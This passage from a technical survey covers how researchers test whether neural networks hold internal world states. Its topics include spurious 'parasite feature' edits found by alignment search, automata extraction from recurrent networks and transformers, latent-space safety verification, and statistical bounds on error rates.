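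The taxi network does distinguish between intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that 91% of intersection directions lie closest to the average direction of intersections with the same legal turns, yet nearly all intersections remain individually readable. They call this arrangement affordance packing. They note that if the network confuses two intersections with similar directions, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can recover its position from earlier moves. This also makes position errors harder to detect in testing, because the network can make a legal turn even when it has the wrong position.

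### Training networks to keep a consistent state

If predicting only the next move encourages coarse groups, predicting further ahead might help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest-path data to predict up to eight turns at once. They found that this draws together histories with a shared future, but can also merge too many histories. In a toy model trained on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, because C and D both lead to E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened the step A→D, which never occurs in those paths.

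To prevent such shortcuts, they also trained each long-range prediction to match the vector that the network computes after reading the actual turns. This brought small gains in compression (from 0.108 to 0.143) and in valid routes with 1% detours (from 69% to 73%), but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train the state update itself. Alongside the transformer, a small network learns to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next item:

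$$\hat h_{t+1}=p_\psi(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

They prove that if this prediction and the next-item prediction are both perfect, the vector h_t contains everything about the past that matters for the future. It is then a complete state, and p_ψ is its transition rule. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because attention lets the model look up earlier items at any later step.

On the random walks, Teoh and colleagues' method scored 0.71 for compression, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With 75% random detours, it produced valid routes 95% of the time, compared with 85%. The ordinary network also improved on the original compression score of 0.50, so much of the improvement must have causes other than the method. Teoh and colleagues also used a narrower network and went through the data six times instead of once. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the released networks with the original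 code, the method's advantage in compression was smaller, with scores of 0.56 and 0.52.

The new objective most clearly improved the transitions. Probes for where each street leads were right 94.8% of the time with it and 81.9% without it. An analyst could also examine p_ψ directly, while the other networks in these experiments have no equivalent component. But p_ψ is needed only for training, and the transformer chooses its turns without it. The proof by Teoh and colleagues also assumes perfect predictions. A check based on p_ψ would therefore need a bound on how far its predicted vectors can drift from the transformer's own over a whole route.

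## Grammar and addition: edits that succeed through unrelated features

Most of the evidence that networks use their world states comes from edits that change the predictions as expected. But an edit can also succeed when the network does not compute the feature in question. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made language models favour "are" over "is" by copying information about the gender of a sentence's subject. English has no rule that makes the choice between "is" and "are" depend on gender, and the unedited models don't follow one.

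### How distributed alignment search works

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers have to locate the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so they apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. They can then change one coordinate and convert the result back to the original coordinates.

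Distributed alignment search learns this map. Take again the network that adds three numbers, supposedly starting with the first two.

1. Choose a layer, and the number of coordinates that will stand for the sum of the first two numbers.
2. Run the network on a base input and on a source input.
3. Rewrite both activation vectors in the new coordinates, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, convert back, and let the network finish.
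4. Compare its output with the algorithm's answer after the corresponding change.
5. Adjust the map, but not the network, to make that answer more probable, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The score is the share of new pairs for which the edited network gives the algorithm's answer, called interchange intervention accuracy. The map is usually a rotation. If the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each copied coordinate, the edit is

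$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

An edit can score perfectly even in a layer that has not yet computed the variable being tested. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and searched each layer for 256 dimensions that held the total. Their edits scored perfectly in every layer, including early ones where the three numbers were still separate. The copied dimensions evidently contained enough information about the source input for later layers to compute its total.

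### Joining gender to verb number

A competent language model must represent a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it also has a direction that steers the verb between singular and plural. Suppose these are the two coordinates of a vector. The first is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. The second is −1 for a singular subject, and the model writes "is" when this coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" then has the vector (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

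The woman's vector minus the man's is (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal between the two axes is (2, 2). Copying along the diagonal from the woman's sentence to the man's therefore changes the man's vector to (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1), and the model writes "are". Copying between two sentences about men changes nothing. These edits alone would suggest that the model computes verb number from gender.

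Copying either coordinate alone does not have this effect. Copying gender leaves the verb coordinate at −1, and copying the verb coordinate changes nothing because both subjects are singular. The diagonal edit works because it adds half the difference in gender to the verb coordinate.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which limits the size of this effect. If the gender values were −0.2 and 0.2, the diagonal edit would raise the verb coordinate only to −0.8. A general linear map can read along one vector, r, and write along another, w:

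$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1.$$

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5), the small gender difference of 0.4 adds 2 to the verb coordinate, and the model outputs "are".

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group are close enough together. If the inputs within a group were too far apart, amplifying the gap between the groups would also change the output for edits within a group. The two directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated facts. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation.

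The proof also assumes that the unedited network agrees with the algorithm. This assumption fails for gender and verb number, so checking the model's ordinary output would be enough to reject this algorithm.

### Two experiments

In both experiments, the alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the new coordinates, and the edit copied one of those two coordinates. This map is only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation.

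For grammar, the researchers trained maps for each layer of Pythia-1b on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The more flexible map shifted the verb strongly in many layers and did better than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5b, it typically changed the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT2-medium, both maps changed the odds by a factor of about 12, so rotation, the standard method, may also find parasite features.

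The second experiment tests an algorithm that a researcher might plausibly propose. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. It might use the method children learn, adding the ones digits and carrying a 1 to the tens when the sum exceeds 9. If so, copying the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for such a carry variable and failed to find one. With the more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, edits at layer 20 gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time.

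Three further tests suggest that this variable is spurious. In the first, the researchers trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. These maps also succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, although no sensible method of addition would change the answer by 7 because of a carry.

In the addition experiment, the researchers moved activations to points across the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Activations from real sums formed two groups, with and without a carry, along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, activations from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

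In the third, they removed the two coordinates. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. The model hardly needs these coordinates to add, although later layers may have compensated for the loss.

The first test is the most persuasive because it produces equally good evidence for nine algorithms that the model almost certainly doesn't use. It doesn't rule out a real carry variable elsewhere, and Sutter and colleagues note that the model could represent one nonlinearly. But the carrying algorithm gets every sum right, so a checker would prove it free of errors. An analyst who trusted the edits would then wrongly conclude the same about the network, which gets nearly one sum in a hundred wrong.

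Testing on new examples does not reliably expose such features. In another experiment, the researchers used an edit to make a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama classified the review as positive or negative. The test sentences used different nouns and adjectives from the training sentences, yet the edit still increased the probability of the intended classification relative to the other by a factor of 37.

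### A longer dispute about learned edits

The danger is greater with nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it. The map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs and returns a vector producing whatever output the algorithm requires.

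Such maps can also be learned in practice. The researchers tested language models on completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Their nonlinear maps reached 100% intervention accuracy even on untrained models. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model had learned the task. The nonlinear maps failed on names that had not occurred in training, so new examples do help against this kind of overfitting. The 2025 paper leaves open how to balance a map's flexibility against its accuracy.

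A related objection to linear edits is that they can succeed through a path the network never uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network that copies its input x through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with x but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected but always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and the hidden values' component along the diagonal of these two units is replaced with its value for x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The edit appears to have found where the network stores x, but it changed the output only by making the second unit nonzero, which no input does.

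They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search to look for the direction that encodes which name comes first, once in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had considered unimportant and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

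| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is the part that three attention heads central to the task don't read. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is real. They consider edits to the residual stream less prone to this illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through the stream.

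Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores cuts the edit's effect by 80%, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. A good direction therefore fails the test. More generally, they argue that activations normally vary partly along directions the next layer ignores, and that methods should be allowed to use this variation.

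Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components share a signal. In a further experiment on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction is likely to work only for that pair.

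The toy example shows that depending on a disconnected part does not by itself make an edit invalid. This doesn't justify the edit along the MLP direction, though, because copying the layer's whole vector failed to shift the answer towards the wrong name. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing edits with whole-vector copying as a general control, since copying involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole vector. Training the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess.

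This control would show that the gender edit works through an unrelated feature, because copying the woman's whole vector, (2, −1), into the man's sentence leaves the verb singular. The control is less useful for the carry, because copying everything from 18 + 11 would produce 29.

*Parasite Features* describes edits that can be spurious even without disconnected directions. The model may use both gender and verb number elsewhere, but the edit is spurious because the model does not use one to compute the other. Makelov's illusions then become a special case. "Unrelated" is hard to define, however. Sutter and colleagues offer signs of it, such as features having no causal connection in the training data, but a carry and a change of ten are connected in arithmetic. The conclusion for addition therefore depends on the additional tests.

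### What protects the board and maze edits

The vectors in most of the Othello and chess edits came from probes. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that probes are trained without regard to the effect of any edit, so training does not reward a probe for combining a square's state with an unrelated steering direction. Sutter and colleagues warn that the two could still coincide by accident. In Othello, for instance, a "mine" disc on E6 makes certain moves more likely to be legal. The probe's vector for that disc could include part of the network's signal for those moves, and adding the vector would then promote the moves without changing the internal board.

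But this shortcut would promote the same moves on every board, and the correct effect depends on the other discs. Changing E6 to "mine" makes C6 legal along the row if C6 is empty and D6 is "yours", but not if D6 is empty. The Othello edits produced almost exactly the right set of legal moves for many different squares, even on boards that no game can reach. To match this result through unrelated features, an edit would have to reproduce much of the game's legality rule, whereas the gender edit only had to shift a choice between two verb forms.

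The chess evidence is weaker, since an edit that only discouraged moves of the deleted piece would produce much of the same effect. In the maze experiments, Spies and colleagues identified the features without looking at the effects of edits, and showed that these features depend on earlier attention heads. An unrelated feature could also pass this second test, however, since gender has upstream causes too. The edits had limited success, and an autoencoder might also merge two unrelated directions into one feature.

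Several controls are still missing. Researchers usually adjust the strength of an edit, and sometimes the choice of layers, until the predictions come out right. A stricter test would choose these settings using one kind of edit, such as changing a disc's colour, and then keep them unchanged when erasing discs, adding discs and changing several squares at once. Testing on new boards alone is not enough, because the edit that linked topic to sentiment also worked on new words.

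The upstream computation also needs a closer test. Researchers could construct pairs of legal games whose boards differ only on E6, and check whether the activations differ along the edited direction by about as much as the edit adds. As a control, they could copy all the activations from one game to the other. They could also remove the E6 direction from the activations in ordinary games. If the network relies on that direction, predictions should get worse for moves whose legality depends on E6 and stay the same for the rest. If all predictions stay the same, either the network has another copy of the information or the successful edits used a path the network does not normally rely on.

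## Automata and compressed dynamics: extracted states that were formally checked

None of the experiments on games, mazes or routes produced a full set of states and all the transitions between them. Researchers have come closer in two simpler settings. In one, they extracted automata from networks trained on languages that a small automaton can describe. In the other, they compressed a physical system's variables into two coordinates and used the compressed version to prove properties of the original system.

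### Learning an automaton by asking questions

L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. A membership query is whether the automaton accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query is whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the unknown one. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence that the proposal classifies wrongly. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used trained networks to answer these questions.

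Suppose someone has trained a network to accept a sequence of 0s and 1s only if it contains no 0. The two states "no 0 so far" and "a 0 has occurred" are enough for this language. The learner starts with the empty sequence, which the network accepts, and then tests the network on 1 and 0. The network accepts 1, so the learner puts it in the same state as the empty sequence. The network rejects 0, so the learner adds a second state. The network also rejects 00 and 01, so both symbols lead from the second state back to itself. Each state now has a transition for each symbol, and the learner returns this two-state automaton as its hypothesis.

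If the network has learned the language perfectly, there is no counterexample. But suppose it wrongly accepts 011. The proposed automaton rejects this sequence because it can never leave the second state. The automaton puts both 0 and 01 in that state, but when a 1 is added to each, the network rejects the first result, 01, and accepts the second, 011.

| History | Network's answer | Answer after one more 1 |
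|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Reject | Reject |
| 01 | Reject | Accept |

The learner gives 01 a state of its own, asks more membership queries and proposes a larger automaton. In effect, it applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If all the answers are correct, L* always finds the smallest automaton for the language.

Answering a membership query takes a single run of the network. An equivalence query is much harder because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer for recurrent networks. They divided the possible values of the network's state vector into regions, treated each region as a state, and used one sample vector from each region to find its transitions. This gave them a second automaton to compare with the one from L*. When the two automata disagreed on a sequence, they ran the network on it. Either the L* automaton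 was wrong and the sequence became a counterexample, or a region was too coarse and they split it.

Every counterexample found this way is real. But when the two automata agree, both may still differ from the network, and Weiss and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of equivalence.

In 36 of the 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, the extraction recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. It was also good at exposing networks that had learned a different language. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but the extraction soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. However, the extraction never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states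 and did little better than chance on the training set.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer recomputes its state from the whole sequence instead of updating a state vector with each new item. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore first approximate the transformer with a machine that does update a state vector, and they describe the resulting transitions as a simulation. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider this step unnecessary and apply the earlier method directly to the vector from which the transformer computes its output. They also extend the method to Moore machines, automata with an output label on every state, so that it covers networks trained to do more than accept or reject.

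The transformers had one layer and a residual stream of 16 dimensions. They were trained on sequences of 32 symbols from seven simple languages and tested on sequences of 100. When the task was to predict the automaton's state, the extraction returned the correct automaton in all three runs for five of the languages and in two of three runs for the other two.

One of those two was parity, the language of sequences with an odd number of 1s, and the transformers had not learned it. They were right 45.8% of the time at the last ten positions of the test sequences, which is no better than guessing. The extraction nevertheless returned the correct parity machine twice. The search for counterexamples begins with short sequences, which the transformers handled well, so it probably stopped before it reached the lengths at which they fail. On average, the extracted machines matched the transformers'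 outputs at the last ten positions 49.6% of the time. A checker could prove that the extracted machine computes parity, but the proof would not apply to the transformer.

Adriaensen and Maene also tried training only on accepted sequences. Many languages have a reject state that no continuation can leave, and accepted sequences never enter it. For the language without 0s, the extracted machines lacked this state. They matched the transformers on every test sequence, but the transformers were wrong at all of the last ten positions. The machines were therefore faithful to the transformers, including their failure to learn the reject state. Records of legal Othello or chess games have the same gap, because they don't show what should follow an illegal move. A formal claim about a network trained on such records has to be restricted to legal histories.

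A common score, sequence accuracy, can hide this error. The network marks which symbols may come next, and the score treats a sequence as rejected once it contains a symbol marked invalid, regardless of later predictions. Suppose the correct language contains only repetitions of 01, and a network has learned a machine that ignores a second 0 in a row instead of rejecting the sequence for good. After 001, this machine is wrongly back in its accepting state. But the network had marked the second 0 as invalid, so the score counts the sequence as correctly rejected. Adriaensen and Maene use this kind of case to argue that a network can have perfect sequence accuracy for a language it has not learned.

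### Proving properties through two coordinates

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) proves a link between the small model and the original system. The researchers consider a system whose full state x can be measured at every step, but whose update rule is unknown. Using samples of states and their successors, they aim to find the starting states from which the system will reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one.

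The usual approach is to divide the state space into cells and check the transitions between them. With ten intervals per variable, six variables give a million cells, while two give only 100. Reed and colleagues therefore train an encoder that maps each state to a point z in a two-dimensional space, called the latent space, and build the finite model there.

1. They restrict the encoder to a class of convex functions, which allows them to enclose the image of a whole region using sampled points. They make the encoded unsafe region slightly too large. For the goal, they keep only points to which no state outside the goal can map.
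2. They divide the latent space into cells that respect these boundaries, and add one unsafe state for everything outside the allowed domain.
3. They learn the dynamics in the latent space. Different original states can share a point z and then move to different points, so they add a coordinate c that distinguishes them. The method, Gaussian process regression, gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. In each dimension, its error satisfies

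$$|\mu(z,c)-g(z,c)|\leq B\,\sigma(z,c),$$

where g is the true successor and B limits how irregular the dynamics can be.

4. They add a transition from one cell to another whenever the predicted successors of the first, allowing for this error, could touch the second.

The resulting abstraction is sound because it includes every real step. By the soundness theorem, if every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, then, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the real system also reaches the goal safely from every state that the encoder maps to that cell. Reed and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 in their experiments.

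The check sorts the cells into three groups. In "yes" cells every path succeeds, and in "no" cells none can. The rest are undecided because some of their paths succeed and others fail, and the failing paths may exist only in the small model.

In one test, the researchers used six variables to describe a three-variable system that spirals towards the origin. The check verified the entire two-dimensional latent space. After they added an obstacle, it verified about 47% of it on average over five trials. Some trajectories crossed the encoded obstacle although the real system avoided it, and a sound check can't verify such cases. After 51 minutes, a check with a coarse grid in the original six dimensions had verified only the states already in the goal.

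The method also verified about 48% of the latent space for a neural-network-controlled robot whose state includes 24 distance readings. One cell near an obstacle contained starting points of both safe and unsafe trajectories, so the only correct verdict for that cell was "undecided".

The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent, that the dynamics are smooth enough for a known B to exist, and that the learned coordinate c accurately represents the differences between states. The small δ does not account for the possibility that one of these assumptions is false.

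### When an encoder discards something important

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) studies what an encoder can discard without making a safety proof impossible. One of its examples is a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. The pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, so a model of the encoded motion can be perfectly accurate. In two simulated runs, the encoder and the controller produced identical histories, so no monitor that receives only these histories can tell the runs apart. But one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

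To certify safety from the encoded state, one needs a score φ(z) that never exceeds the true safety margin h(x) for any reachable state x, where a negative h means that the system is unsafe. Mootz and colleagues prove that no such score exists for a system in which a hidden quantity has no effect on the encoded state, grows by itself and can make the system arbitrarily unsafe. If the differences between hidden quantities shrink over time instead, a safety score can carry over with a finite loss:

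$$h(x(t))\geq-\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\right).$$

Here γ is the largest error of the latent model, L limits how steeply φ can change, and α sets how fast the controller may let φ fall. The last term, the fiber defect, accounts for information the encoder discards. Among reachable states with the same encoding, it is the largest amount by which true safety can drop below that of a chosen reference state. The bound also requires that φ not exceed the true safety of any reference state. Because the right side is usually negative, a designer must require a higher score to guarantee safety, and then check that the controller can maintain it.

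For a linear system where safety is also a linear function of the state, a finite loss is possible if and only if safety doesn't depend on any hidden component that grows. The proof assumes that the observable part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded, and that no hidden component is on the borderline between growth and decay. To show that a finite loss is impossible when safety does depend on a growing component, the proof also assumes that the starting states include a small range around one whose safety margin stays bounded.

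Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole. One encoder in each pair was also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable. These encoders had a larger average error in the latent model (1.29 compared with 0.96) but a smaller median estimated fiber defect (0.03 compared with 0.80). The estimated loss left a usable range of safety scores for 29 of these 30 encoders, and for none of the 29 other encoders that kept the cart on the track. The results show that a model can predict its own encoded state well and still be a poor basis for a safety proof. The estimates came from samples, so they do not certify any encoder.

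### The same steps for a decoded board

When a board is decoded from a transformer, the network and probe together act as the encoder. The states that share an encoding are all the move histories after which the probe outputs the same board. A sound model would have to include every move the network might output after any of these histories, and every board the probe might output next.

Reed and colleagues can cover a whole cell from a limited number of samples because similar states have similar successors. Move histories lack this smoothness. Replacing one early move in Othello can change discs across the board, and there is no known bound on how much it can change the network's next choice. An analyst would need to derive such a bound from the network's weights, or prove that the network computes its moves from the board alone.

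Information left out of the decoded board would also have to fade or be irrelevant to the claim. In the networks examined so far, this information included the players' estimated strength, the length of the game and weak signals for other taxi positions. There is no general reason to expect such information to fade in a transformer, because the model can attend to the first move at any later step.

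Safety margins are also less useful in a board game, because a move is either legal or illegal, whereas a robot can compensate for a small error by staying further from the edge. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, note that with a yes-or-no label, the fiber defect reaches 1 as soon as two states with the same encoding have different labels. They propose measuring overlap instead, by grouping similar encodings and actions into cells and calculating the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to reject every unsafe transition in the data. In chess, if a decoder reports only the 64 squares, the filter would have to refuse legal castling whenever the data include an illegal attempt with the same arrangement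 of pieces.

### Too many boards to list

Even with proven transitions, a checker could not visit the boards one by one. The table compares the number of ways to fill the squares with estimates of how many positions the games contain.

| | Othello | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Contents per square | 3 | 13 |
| Ways to fill 64 squares | 3⁶⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 13⁶⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁷¹ |
| Estimated positions | 10²⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ |

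The Othello estimate is an older one that *Othello is Solved* (2023) cites. The chess estimate comes from Tromp's web page *John's Chess Playground*. Gourion (2021) explains in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* that Tromp generated a million random positions and checked how many were legal. Tromp counts positions as different if they differ in the player to move, castling rights or en passant. The rules exclude nearly all raw chess boards, but far too many remain to list. Listing even the Othello positions at a billion per second would take about 300 billion years.

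The number of histories is even larger. *Othello is Solved* estimates about 10⁵⁸ possible game records, assuming ten choices at each of 58 moves. Until someone proves that the decoded board is complete for the network, these histories are the states to check. If the network always plays its top-ranked move for one side, only the opponent's 29 or so moves branch, which leaves about 10²⁹ records.

Symbolic model checking uses formulas to describe sets of states instead of listing each state. Two bits can record the content of an Othello square, so 128 bits can describe a board. The formula "D4 is empty" covers a third of all raw boards, and another formula, T(b, b′), can define when board b′ may follow board b.

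Take the claim that the four centre squares are never empty. Write I(b) for "all four are occupied on board b". The claim is true at the start of the game, so it remains to show that no move can break it:

$$I(b)\wedge T(b,b')\Rightarrow I(b').$$

A solver searches for a pair of boards that violates this formula. Othello discs never leave the board, so the solver finds none, and the claim holds for every board a game can reach. The difficulty of the search depends more on the formulas than on the number of boards, though formulas can become too complicated to solve.

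The rules of Othello fit into a manageable formula, but to prove something about a network's moves, T also has to describe how the network computes them. Without a simpler description, T must include the arithmetic of every layer for the entire move history. A decoded board would shorten the formula considerably if someone proved that a compact rule determines the network's moves from the board. The rules found so far for single Othello neurons are only approximate.

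### What a clean test record is worth

Without a proof, an analyst can still put a statistical limit on the error rate. Suppose a network makes no errors in 10,000 independent tests. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting the probability to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10000}\approx 0.0003,$$

so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.03%.

The tests have to be independent, but positions from the same game are not, and 10,000 positions could come from fewer than 200 games. It is safer to count each whole game as one test. If 10,000 games then produce no errors, the upper limit on the share of games with an error is about 0.03%.

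Small error rates per move also add up. If Othello-GPT made 60 moves at its ordinary error rate of 0.01% and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move would be

$$1-0.9999^{60}\approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. Dependence between errors can't raise the chance above 60 × 0.01% = 0.6%, but it can lower it if errors tend to occur in the same games.

These figures apply only to games drawn from the same distribution as the test games. They would not hold against an opponent that searches for the network's mistakes, as the strongest opponent in the chess experiments did.

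Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account for this limitation in their guarantee. They use recorded runs of a system that steers by camera to build a model with an interval for each uncertain transition probability. In such a model, a transition that never occurred in 10,000 independent attempts could have an interval from 0 to 0.03%, whereas a model that keeps only recorded transitions would omit it. A model checker then calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the intervals allow. The result holds with a stated confidence for the environment that produced the recordings. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more data and estimate the probability that its behaviour still falls within the intervals.

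An agent can also change the distribution by learning to act differently. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contain almost no visits to it and none of the forklifts that drive there.
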